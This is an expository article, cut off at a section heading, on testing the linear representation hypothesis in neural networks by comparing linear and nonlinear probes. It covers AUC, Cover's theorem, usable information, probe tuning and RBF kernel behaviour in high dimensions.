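# Testing the linear representation hypothesis by comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers

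## The linear representation hypothesis and how classifiers test it

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in their activation space. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. If a layer outputs 768 numbers, each photograph becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space. A concept, in this literature, is any property of the input that people can label, such as "wearing glasses" for a photograph or "false statement" for a sentence. If the hypothesis holds for glasses, photographs with glasses tend to lie further along some direction in that space than photographs without them.

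The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector seems to turn a male word into its female counterpart. The pattern holds for some analogies much better than others. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, gave correct answers for 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its present wording in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they review uses the hypothesis to justify linear methods rather than testing it.

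### A table of activations

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand photographs of faces, each labeled for whether the person wears glasses. She runs every photograph through a trained image model, keeping its weights frozen, and records the activations at one layer. The rest of her analysis uses only a table with one row per photograph, 768 columns of activations and a column for the label.

She trains a classifier, called a probe, on this table to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "glasses" if this score is above zero. The score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activations, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are both linear probes, and differ only in how they choose *w* and *b*. The boundary between the two predictions is flat, and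 *w* is perpendicular to it. Researchers call *w* a concept activation vector when they use it to represent the concept. They also use that name for the average activations with glasses minus the average without. A nonlinear probe can have a curved boundary. Common choices are a small neural network, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares examples by the distance between them, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables.

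The researcher has to score each probe on held-out photographs, which she didn't use to train it. With 768 columns and up to 769 training photographs, barring coincidences, some flat boundary fits any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. A probe can therefore score perfectly on its training photographs without having learned anything that holds for new ones.

The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every held-out photograph with glasses is paired with every one without, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the probe gives the higher score to the photograph with glasses. With 100 photographs of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.93 means that the probe ordered 9,300 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Accuracy is more misleading than AUC when few of the faces wear glasses. If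 one face in twenty does, a probe that always predicts "no glasses" is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) apply this method to CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "bald". They freeze three image models (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP) and train the probes on their final-layer outputs, using up to 500 photographs with an attribute and 500 without. The probes include linear classifiers (logistic regression and a linear SVM) and nonlinear ones (an RBF SVM and TabPFN).

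### Three claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people use "linear representation" to mean at least three different things.

The mildest version of the hypothesis is that a linear probe can read the concept on examples outside its training set, which makes the concept linearly accessible. Lee and colleagues turn this into a definition that an experiment can refute. They fix the model, the layer, the concept and the population of inputs, choose a loss and a tolerance, and ask whether any weights *w* and bias *b* keep the expected loss within the tolerance. Changing any of these choices can change the answer. For example, anyone who knows whose turn it is in the board game Othello can convert the labels "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours". But when Nanda and colleagues trained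 linear probes on a network that had learned from Othello game records, the probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, and "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

A stronger claim is that the concept has a single direction. Adding glasses to a face, with nothing else changed, should then move the activations along the same vector whoever the face belongs to. Linear accessibility does not imply this. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can detect Tuesday, but no single direction captures the whole week. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, would still call that encoding linear, although it uses a plane where others expect a line. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it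 determines which experiments count as counterexamples.

The claim that matters most in practice is that steering should work. Moving the activations along a concept's direction should change the model's behaviour as if the concept had changed, and leave everything else alone. For example, adding the glasses vector to the activations for a bare face should make a captioning model mention glasses. A good probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, follows linear probes with steering vectors because probes often find features with no causal role in the model.

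The vector used to detect a concept can differ from the vector that changes it, even when both the representation and the probe are linear. Take a layer with two units, where glasses add (1, 0) to the activations and a smile adds (1, 1), so a smiling face with glasses gives (2, 1). A smile must not affect the output of a probe for glasses, so the probe's weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give 1 with glasses and 0 without, whether or not the face is smiling. But adding (1, −1) to the activations adds the glasses vector twice and subtracts the smile vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) bases its theory on this distinction between the vectors that represent features and the vectors that probe for them.

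Yao and colleagues give a general reason why displacements of the activations and probe weights are different kinds of object. Doubling one coordinate of the activations and halving it again in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles every displacement along that coordinate and halves the matching probe weight. Park and colleagues show that the two do coincide under a special inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles, that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 support the construction, though the proof covers only the last layer.

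When attributes are correlated in the data, a direction that detects one may also change another when used for steering. If older people wear glasses more often, for example, a glasses probe may put weight on signs of age, and steering with it may then make the face look older. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured such side effects on CelebA. They erased an attribute's direction from the activations of faces that lacked the attribute, which should change nothing, and measured how much the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicts whether the face is male changed. On DINOv2, erasing the directions found by a linear SVM changed that accuracy by 0.02 percentage points on average. Erasing the difference-of-means directions changed it by 15.3 points, although they detected the attributes nearly as well, with an average AUC of 0.83 against 0.88 for the SVM.

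Erasing a direction can also work well even when the direction is a poor detector. In two tests with watermarked images, one method's directions detected the watermark with F1 scores of only 0.51 and 0.54 (where 1 is perfect), but erasing them restored 96% and 85% of the accuracy lost to the watermark. The linear SVM's directions detected the watermark much better, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.97, but erasing them restored only 61% and 31% of the lost accuracy.

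### Why training might produce directions

Nobody designs these directions into a network, so their appearance needs an explanation. For language models, one explanation starts at the last layer, where the model scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of its final activations with a vector for that word. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between any two words' probabilities is a linear function of the activations.

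Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, combine this with an assumption about where text comes from: hidden discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next word. A model that predicts the next word as well as possible must match the probabilities that those concepts produce. From this they derive

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*c*₁ | *x*), log *p*(*c*₂ | *x*), …] + *b*

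where *f*(*x*) is the final activation vector for the context *x*, each *c* is one possible combination of concept values, and *A* and *b* are the same for all contexts. So the activations are approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of the concepts. The result needs several conditions. The context and next word together must almost determine the concepts, the word vectors must be varied enough to span the space, and for a suitable set of reference words, swapping one for another must shift the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, reach linear encodings by a related route through log-odds, and in their experiments linear structure also emerged where that argument does not require it.

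These derivations describe the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The theory makes linear encodings less surprising, but finding out whether layer 12 encodes glasses linearly still requires an experiment.

### Where the method comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without affecting it. They trained a separate probe at each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the image. The probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block.

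A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. Their linear probes measured how easy a layer's information is to use. Testing whether the information is there at all requires a more flexible classifier, which is why researchers train a nonlinear probe beside the linear one. Montavon and colleagues had already used a nonlinear method in 2011, when they passed each layer's activations through an RBF kernel before fitting a linear classifier. Deeper layers needed fewer kernel components for good performance.

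Neuroscientists were making similar comparisons on brain scans, using decoders that predict what a person is seeing from the pattern of activity across voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. *What Makes a Pattern?* (2012) explains the usual interpretation, which is that connected brain regions could use the information directly if a linear decoder works, but that the information needs further processing first if only a nonlinear one works. Kamitani and Tong, for instance, used linear classifiers to decode the orientation of lines from early visual cortex. The article also gives a warning that applies to neural networks. A nonlinear decoder might recover faces from the voxels in early visual cortex even though the neurons there do not explicitly code for faces, because the decoder would be doing processing that the brain does at a later stage.

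### The comparison and its four outcomes

To test the hypothesis, researchers split a table of activations into training and held-out rows, train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same training rows, and score both on the same held-out rows. The accuracy gap is the nonlinear score minus the linear score. The comparison helps because a linear AUC of 0.88 is hard to judge alone. The probe may be missing a curved pattern, or the labels may be too noisy for any classifier to do better. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore use their nonlinear probes to set an upper bound on detection.

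Comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers directly tests only whether a concept is linearly accessible. It does not measure how editing activations changes the model's output, so it cannot show that steering would work. It also cannot show that the concept has a single direction, because a linear probe needs only some direction that separates the labels in this data.

With invented AUCs for the glasses label, the possible outcomes and their usual readings are these:

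| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Usual reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | The layer encodes glasses linearly |
| 0.53 | 0.54 | The layer does not encode glasses |
| 0.71 | 0.95 | The layer encodes glasses, but nonlinearly |
| 0.93 | 0.88 | The nonlinear probe has overfitted |

When linear and nonlinear probes agree, researchers usually keep the linear one. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) say in a footnote to *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* that they tried small neural networks as probes, reached the same conclusions, and reported the linear results. Agreement is good evidence that information is linearly accessible when both probes score high, but much weaker evidence that it is absent when both score low, because both may have had too few examples or the wrong kind of flexibility.

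If a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a linear one, the result challenges the linear representation hypothesis, though how much depends on the version. Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent only some features this way. One well-established counterexample would refute the strong form, but no number of them would refute the weak form, because it doesn't specify which features are linear. Before a gap between the probes counts as a counterexample, however, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the nonlinear probe worked out the concept for itself.

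With limited data, a linear probe can outperform a nonlinear one, even though the nonlinear probe could also draw a flat boundary. *Comparative Study of SVM Methods Combined with Voxel Selection for Object Category Classification on fMRI Data* (2011) describes earlier work in which an RBF SVM did significantly worse than a linear SVM when there were many voxels, and about equally well when there were few. Cox and colleagues found that nonlinear SVMs did better with few features and linear ones did better with many, which suggests overfitting. The activations of modern networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a nonlinear probe meant to serve as the upper bound can also do worse than a linear one.

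## What the accuracy gap measures

Even if a linear and a nonlinear probe for glasses both score 0.89 on held-out photographs, the layer may not encode glasses linearly. A curved boundary might beat every flat one by five points, but the nonlinear probe may have had too little data to find it. Interpreting the accuracy gap therefore requires distinguishing the best score that the activations allow from the score that a particular probe reaches.

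### Two ceilings and two shortfalls

The best possible accuracy, A∗, is that of a hypothetical classifier that uses the true probability *p*(*h*) that the person wears glasses, given the activations *h*, and predicts the likelier label. A∗ is the average, over all photographs, of the larger of *p*(*h*) and 1 − *p*(*h*). Even this classifier makes mistakes if some faces with and without glasses produce the same activations, or if some photographs have the wrong label.

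The best linear accuracy, A∗ₗ, is the highest accuracy that any flat boundary could reach on the same distribution. It can equal A∗ but never exceed it, because the ideal classifier is the best of all classifiers, including linear ones. The researcher wants to know the true gap, A∗ − A∗ₗ.

She can't observe either ceiling. She has two fitted probes, and each falls short of its own ceiling by some amount, so

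measured gap = (A∗ − nonlinear shortfall) − (A∗ₗ − linear shortfall)

= (A∗ − A∗ₗ) − (nonlinear shortfall − linear shortfall)

The measured gap equals the true gap only if both probes fall short by the same amount, and there is little reason to expect that. A linear probe falls short when it has too few photographs to find the best weights, or when the researcher fits it with poor settings. A nonlinear probe has the same problems, and they are usually worse because it can fit more possible boundaries. Its form may also be too limited to represent the ideal boundary, however many photographs it trains on, as can happen with a neural network that has only ten hidden units.

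Invented numbers show how far the measured gap can stray:

| Case | A∗ | A∗ₗ | Nonlinear shortfall | Linear shortfall | Nonlinear score | Linear score | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden gap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| False gap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Reversed gap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.05 |

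The hidden gap is the tie described above. The true gap is 0.05, but the nonlinear probe falls short of its best possible accuracy by 0.05 more than the linear one does, so the measured gap is zero. A badly tuned linear probe is enough to produce the false gap. The measured gap of 0.05 seems to refute linearity, even though no curved boundary would improve on the best flat one. A reversed gap is easier to interpret because the true gap can't be negative. Apart from sampling noise, a negative measurement means that the nonlinear probe fell further short of its best possible accuracy than the linear one did.

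The same algebra works for AUC, with the best possible AUC and the best linear AUC as the ceilings. The shortfalls may differ from those for accuracy, because a misplaced threshold lowers the accuracy of a probe that has found the right direction but doesn't change its AUC.

### Why a nonlinear probe is not an upper bound

A fitted nonlinear probe can score lower than a linear one, so its score is not a guaranteed upper bound on detection. Researchers treat it as one because a flexible boundary should do at least as well as a flat one, which is true of the ideal classifier but not always of a fitted probe.

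A fitted probe's score is a lower estimate of A∗, because no classifier has a true accuracy above A∗. If a nonlinear probe scores 0.89, A∗ is at least about 0.89 but could be higher. Similarly, the linear probe's score is a lower estimate of A∗ₗ. The difference between the two scores could therefore be above or below the true gap.

A probe's held-out score can differ from its true accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy is 0.95 and the researcher tests the probe on 1,000 held-out photographs, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a score of 0.96 would be unremarkable. Reporting the best held-out score from twenty probes makes a lucky result more likely. Significance tests can account for this noise, but they can't measure how far a probe falls short of its ceiling.

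Zhou and Srikumar (2021) argue in *DIRECTPROBE* that the quality of a representation depends on the best classifier for it, and nobody can try every classifier. When they repeatedly trained the same classifier to recognize the senses of prepositions, its accuracy varied by as much as 8%. On such a task, a gap of two or three points between a linear and a nonlinear probe would mean little if each were trained only once.

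The one reliable upper bound on the accuracy gap comes from the linear probe. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the true gap is at most one minus the linear probe's true accuracy. If a linear probe is right 99% of the time, no nonlinear classifier can beat it by more than one percentage point. A linear accuracy of 89% allows a gap of up to eleven points, so researchers still need the nonlinear probe.

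Learning curves give a rough idea of how far each probe falls short of the best possible accuracy. The researcher can train both probes on 250, 500 and 1,000 photographs and plot their held-out scores. If the linear score has levelled off while the nonlinear score is still rising, more data would probably widen the gap. A flat curve is weaker evidence that a probe has reached the best possible accuracy, since a nonlinear probe of the wrong form also levels off.

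### Usable information

A∗ and A∗ₗ differ only in which classifiers are allowed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a general definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes that output probabilities. A predictor's penalty on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

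Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average penalty that any member of *V* can achieve when it sees the activations *X*, and let *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) be the lowest it can achieve without them. The usable information is the reduction:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

If half the faces have glasses, the best prediction without activations is a 50% probability of glasses, which gives an average log loss of one bit per photograph. Suppose the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.6 bits, and the best classifier in some larger family reduces it to 0.3. Then linear probes can use 0.4 bits of information from the activations, and the larger family can use 0.7. The 0.3-bit difference corresponds to the true accuracy gap, but the two measures can rank layers differently because log loss depends on the predicted probabilities, while accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes.

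Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the activations. A linear probe ignores them when all its weights are zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging a family never raises its lowest penalty. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

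They illustrate why the family matters with an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure, it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who can't break the code, it contains almost no usable information. Decryption adds no information by Shannon's measure, but it makes the information usable. Linearly usable information can grow from layer to layer in the same way, as it did in Alain and Bengio's probes of ResNet-50. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little that linear predictors can use.

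The code is also an extreme case in which both classifiers score low even though the concept is present. A linear probe and an RBF SVM would both fail on a well-encrypted label, although A∗ would be 1. The comparison can measure only whether one family of classifiers predicts the label from the activations more accurately than another.

Estimating usable information from a sample introduces the shortfalls again. If the log probabilities always lie between −*B* and *B*, Xu and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − 2δ an estimate from *n* training examples is wrong by at most

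4*R* + 2*B* √(2 log(1/δ) / *n*)

Here *R* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise in *n* examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as much data. More flexible families have a larger *R*, so the guarantee for them is weaker. But even linear probes can fit noise well in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Cover's theorem

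In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) calculated how many of the possible yes-or-no labelings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce without error. The count, given by what is now known as Cover's function-counting theorem, depends only on the number of points and the number of adjustable weights, as long as the points are in general position. Points in general position have no special alignments, such as three on one line or four in one plane.

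Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. For example, a straight line can produce all eight two-class labelings of three corners of a square. For six of these, some separating line passes exactly through the fourth corner, and nudging that line can give the corner either label. For the other two, the fourth corner can take only one label. A line can therefore produce 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 of the 16 labelings of all four corners. In the two it can't produce, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

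In general, let *C*(*p*, *N*) be the number of labelings of *p* points that a flat boundary with *N* adjustable weights can reproduce, counting the constant as a weight. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so

*C*(*p* + 1, *N*) = *C*(*p*, *N*) + *C*(*p*, *N* − 1)

Solving this recursion and dividing by the 2ᵖ possible labelings shows that the fraction of labelings a flat boundary can reproduce equals the chance of getting at most *N* − 1 heads in *p* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

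The researcher's linear probe has 768 weights and a constant, so *N* is 769. With 1,000 photographs, the fraction of labelings it can reproduce is the chance of at most 768 heads in 999 tosses. The average number of heads is 499.5 and the standard deviation is about 15.8, so 768 is 17 standard deviations above average. The probe would fail to reproduce fewer than one labeling in 10⁶⁰. With 1,538 photographs, a flat boundary can reproduce exactly half of all labelings, and with 2,000 it can reproduce almost none. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two points per weight. The capacity may be lower on real activations, because they often lie close to a space with fewer dimensions.

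Cover also called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training set perfectly give it different labels. When the labels are random and there are fewer than about two training points per weight, almost every new point is ambiguous, so a perfect fit is almost no evidence that the classifier will label a new photograph correctly. Cover pointed out that his calculation leaves out two things that help with real data: points from the same category tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary midway between the categories. Measuring how much these help requires held-out photographs.

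The theorem also applies to some curved boundaries. A quadratic boundary is linear in its coefficients, and in 768 dimensions it has 296,065 of them, so it could fit any labeling of 296,065 photographs in general position. If a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on training data, that is evidence only that the nonlinear probe is more flexible.

Training accuracy is weak evidence for or against linearity. Zhou and Srikumar trained linear SVMs to identify parts of speech from the activations of five language models. The SVMs fitted the training words perfectly for four of the models and reached 99.97% accuracy on RoBERTa-large. Zhou and Srikumar took the imperfect fit as a sign that the best classifier for RoBERTa-large was not linear, but a few mislabeled words could also explain the errors. They also warn against concluding from a perfect linear fit that a linear classifier is best.

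### How tuning the linear probe moves the gap

If many flat boundaries fit the training data perfectly, something other than training error has to choose among them. For logistic regression, that is usually a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The probe minimizes

average log loss + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, separable data have no best solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating boundary always lowers the loss a little more.

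In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this situation is common in language models. They tested 28 layers on each of six datasets, which included film reviews labeled for sentiment, hate speech, and true or false statements. A linear SVM separated the training labels perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. Some of the fits failed to converge, so the researchers treat the count as a rough indication.

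They then use a simplified mathematical model to explain what the penalty does. In this model the concept is perfectly linear. An input's position along one true direction is a standard normal variable *Z*, and the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−κ*Z*)), so a larger κ means less noisy labels. The fitted weights have a part along the true direction and a perpendicular part, which is noise. For a given κ, accuracy depends only on the ratio of their lengths.

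With κ = 2, their formula gives the ideal classifier an accuracy of about 0.78, because the labels are noisy. The ideal classifier is linear, so A∗ and A∗ₗ are equal. If the fitted weights contain as much noise as signal, which puts them 45 degrees away from the true direction, accuracy falls to about 0.68. If a nonlinear probe scored 0.75, the seven-point gap would look like evidence of nonlinear structure, although there is none. The value of λ and the number of examples per dimension determine how much noise the weights contain, and the best λ can be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

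Gao and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on six instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. One version of their linear probe used a fixed penalty of λ = 1/*n*, which is equivalent to the default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. For the tuned version, they tried 100 penalties and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. They compared both with xRFM, a nonlinear method based on kernels that adapt to the features that matter for the task. For every probe, they chose the best layer on the validation set and measured accuracy on held-out examples:

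| Activations | Linear, fixed penalty | Linear, tuned penalty | Nonlinear (xRFM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six models and six datasets | 83.6% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Hate speech, Qwen2.5-32B | 68.3% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Statements about cities, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

With the fixed penalty, a researcher would have reported an average gap of 2.8 points in favour of the nonlinear probe. Tuning the penalty removes that gap, and on hate speech it removes a gap of 7.6 points. For the statements about cities, tuning made little difference because the fixed penalty already worked well. Since the effect varies between datasets, a researcher can't correct for poor tuning by subtracting a standard amount.

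The comparison does not prove that the true gap is zero. After choosing the penalty, Gao and colleagues retrained the linear probes on both the training and validation sets but trained xRFM on the training set alone, so the linear probes had about 25% more examples. This makes the tuned probe's lead of 0.3 points hard to interpret. The fixed-penalty probe also had the extra data and still lost to xRFM, so the false gap might have been larger with equal data.

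Even after tuning, the nonlinear probe leads on the statements about cities when accuracy is averaged over all layers instead of taken from the best one. It leads on all six models, by 2.4 points on average. Part of that lead depends on how Gao and colleagues split the data. When they kept all statements about a given city on the same side of the split, the lead fell to 1.3 points. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, the linear probe had led by 1.9 points at its best layer, and the same change left the two probes level.

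Both probes did better on CounterFact when no subject appeared in both the training and held-out sets, the opposite of what ordinary leakage would produce. This may be because the dataset contains true and false statements about the same subject. Their activations are probably similar, so a held-out statement may have a close neighbour in the training set with the opposite label. That would mislead a kernel method more than a linear probe, and xRFM did gain more from the change (3.4 points, against 1.5 for the linear probe). This explanation would not account for the results on statements about cities, where the linear probe gained more.

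*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other choices that affect a probe's accuracy: the optimizer, when training stops and how the researcher handles unequal class sizes. Each can change one probe's shortfall more than the other's. A fair comparison therefore requires using the same examples for both probes, tuning them with equal effort and choosing every setting without looking at the held-out data. Even then the shortfalls may differ, because a nonlinear probe can need far more examples than a linear one to come equally close to its ceiling.

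## How an RBF support vector machine finds nonlinear structure, and when it cannot

The RBF support vector machine (SVM) is a popular nonlinear probe because it can draw almost any boundary and has only two main settings. It classifies a photograph by comparing the network's activations for that photograph with those for the training photographs. This works well when the activations vary mostly along a few directions. But when they vary equally along hundreds of directions, an SVM with a thousand training examples behaves almost like a linear classifier, so its matching the linear probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the encoding is linear.

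### The margin and the votes

Give each training photograph a label *y*ᵢ, which is +1 with glasses and −1 without, and let *s*ᵢ = *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* be its score. A linear SVM chooses *w* and *b* to minimize

½‖*w*‖² + *C* · Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

A photograph adds nothing to the sum if its score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The surfaces where the score is 1 and −1 are 2/‖*w*‖ apart, so smaller weights widen this gap, called the margin. *C* sets the penalty for photographs that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

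The best weights are a combination of the training activations, *w* = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and *C*. Photographs strictly outside the margin have αᵢ = 0 and don't affect the boundary. The others are the support vectors. The solution also satisfies Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0, so the two classes have equal total weight.

The score of a new photograph is therefore Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ·*h*) + *b*, which depends on the activations only through inner products. An RBF SVM replaces the inner product with a different measure of similarity, or kernel:

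*k*(*h*, *h*′) = exp(−γ‖*h* − *h*′‖²)

It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score becomes

*s*(*h*) = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ *k*(*h*ᵢ, *h*) + *b*

Each support vector adds a term to the new photograph's score. The term has the sign of the support vector's label, and it is larger in size the closer the support vector is to the photograph. The boundary lies where these terms and *b* sum to zero, and it can bend around clusters of either class.

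### Four points that no line can separate

The standard example of nonlinear structure is exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and the label is positive when they have the same sign. The positive points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any linear score with bias *b*, the scores of the two positive points sum to 2*b*, and so do the scores of the two negative points. If a line separated the classes, the first sum would be positive and the second negative, so no such line exists.

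An RBF SVM with γ = 1 and *C* = 1 gives all four points a weight of 1, and by symmetry *b* can be 0. Neighbouring corners have a squared distance of 4, so their similarity is *e*⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. Opposite corners have a squared distance of 8, so their similarity is *e*⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. At (1, 1), the point itself contributes 1, the opposite corner adds 0.0003 and the two neighbours subtract 0.018 each, giving a score of about 0.96. The score is the same at (−1, −1) and about −0.96 at the two negative points.

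The SVM also classifies the rest of the plane correctly. The four votes at any point (*u*, *v*) factor into

*s*(*u*, *v*) = *g*(*u*) · *g*(*v*), where *g*(*u*) = exp(−(*u* − 1)²) − exp(−(*u* + 1)²)

Since *g*(*u*) has the same sign as *u*, the score is positive exactly when *u* and *v* have the same sign, and the boundary is the two axes.

### What C and γ do

γ determines how far a vote reaches. With γ = 100, the SVM still classifies the four corners perfectly, but at (0.5, 0.5) the largest vote is *e*⁻⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. It has memorized the corners and learned almost nothing about the space between them.

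A very small γ makes the SVM nearly linear. When *z* is small, exp(−*z*) is close to 1 − *z*, so each vote is approximately

1 − γ‖*h*ᵢ‖² − γ‖*h*‖² + 2γ(*h*ᵢ·*h*)

The first and third terms are the same for every support vector, and the two classes have equal total weight, so these terms cancel. The second term doesn't depend on the new photograph, so it adds only a constant. This leaves 2γ(Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*h*ᵢ)·*h* plus a constant, which is a linear score.

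*C* limits how much weight the SVM can give any one training photograph. A small *C* produces a wide margin and lets the SVM misclassify some training photographs, while a large *C* makes it fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones. The best *C* depends on γ. On the XOR points with γ = 0.01, the score at (1, 1) is only 0.0015 when all the weights are 1, so the SVM needs much larger weights, and therefore a much larger *C*, to reach a score of 1. Researchers therefore usually search over a grid of values for *C* and γ, spaced by factors of about ten, and choose the pair that does best on validation data.

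Scaling also matters because a column with much larger values than the others dominates every distance. Researchers therefore usually standardize the columns first, using the means and standard deviations of the training rows. In scikit-learn, the default γ is 1/(*dv*), where *d* is the number of columns and *v* is the variance of the whole table. Standardized data has a variance of 1, so the default becomes 1/*d*.

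### Why the kernel flattens out in many dimensions

Suppose the table has 768 columns of independent standard normal numbers and γ = 1/768. The squared distance between two rows is a sum of 768 terms that average 2 each, so its mean is 1,536. The random variation in the terms largely cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 78. The exponent in the kernel is therefore about −2 ± 0.1, and most pairs of rows have a similarity between 0.11 and 0.17, so no row is particularly close to any other.

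Over such a narrow range, the exponential is almost a straight line. If the exponent is −2 + ε, the similarity is

*e*⁻²(1 + ε + ε²/2 + …)

With ε around 0.1, the squared term is about 0.005, a twentieth of the linear term. If only the linear term matters, the cancellation for small γ applies here too, so the score is linear in the activations and the SVM's decision boundary is nearly flat despite its nonlinear kernel.

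This is enough to hide XOR when the pattern occupies two of the 768 columns and standard normal noise fills the other 766. A row's corner changes its squared distance to another row by at most 8, while the noise changes it by about 78. At a corner, the four votes that added up to 0.96 now add up to (1 − *e*^(−4γ))², or about 0.00003, even before the noise shrinks them. The noise also makes each vote vary by about 10%.

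A larger γ separates the corners better but also magnifies the noise. With γ = 1, the exponent for a typical pair is around −1,536, so each row is similar only to itself. Every new row then scores almost exactly *b*, so the SVM predicts the same class for all of them.

*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) gives a general result for kernel matrices, which list the similarities between all pairs of rows in a table. It assumes that the numbers of rows and columns grow in proportion, that each row is a linear mixture of independent random numbers, and that the variance stays bounded in every direction. When γ scales as 1/*d*, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of three parts. The first is linear in the inner products of the rows, the second contains constants and terms that depend only on the rows' lengths, and the third adds the same number to every diagonal entry. So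 the kernel can still pick up a concept that the network encodes in the length of its activation vector, but most other curvature disappears.

For the example with 768 columns, the extra number on the diagonal of the kernel matrix is 1 − 3*e*⁻² ≈ 0.59. It increases each training row's similarity only to itself, which lets an RBF SVM fit its training labels perfectly while its predictions on new rows are almost linear.

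### How many examples a quadratic boundary needs

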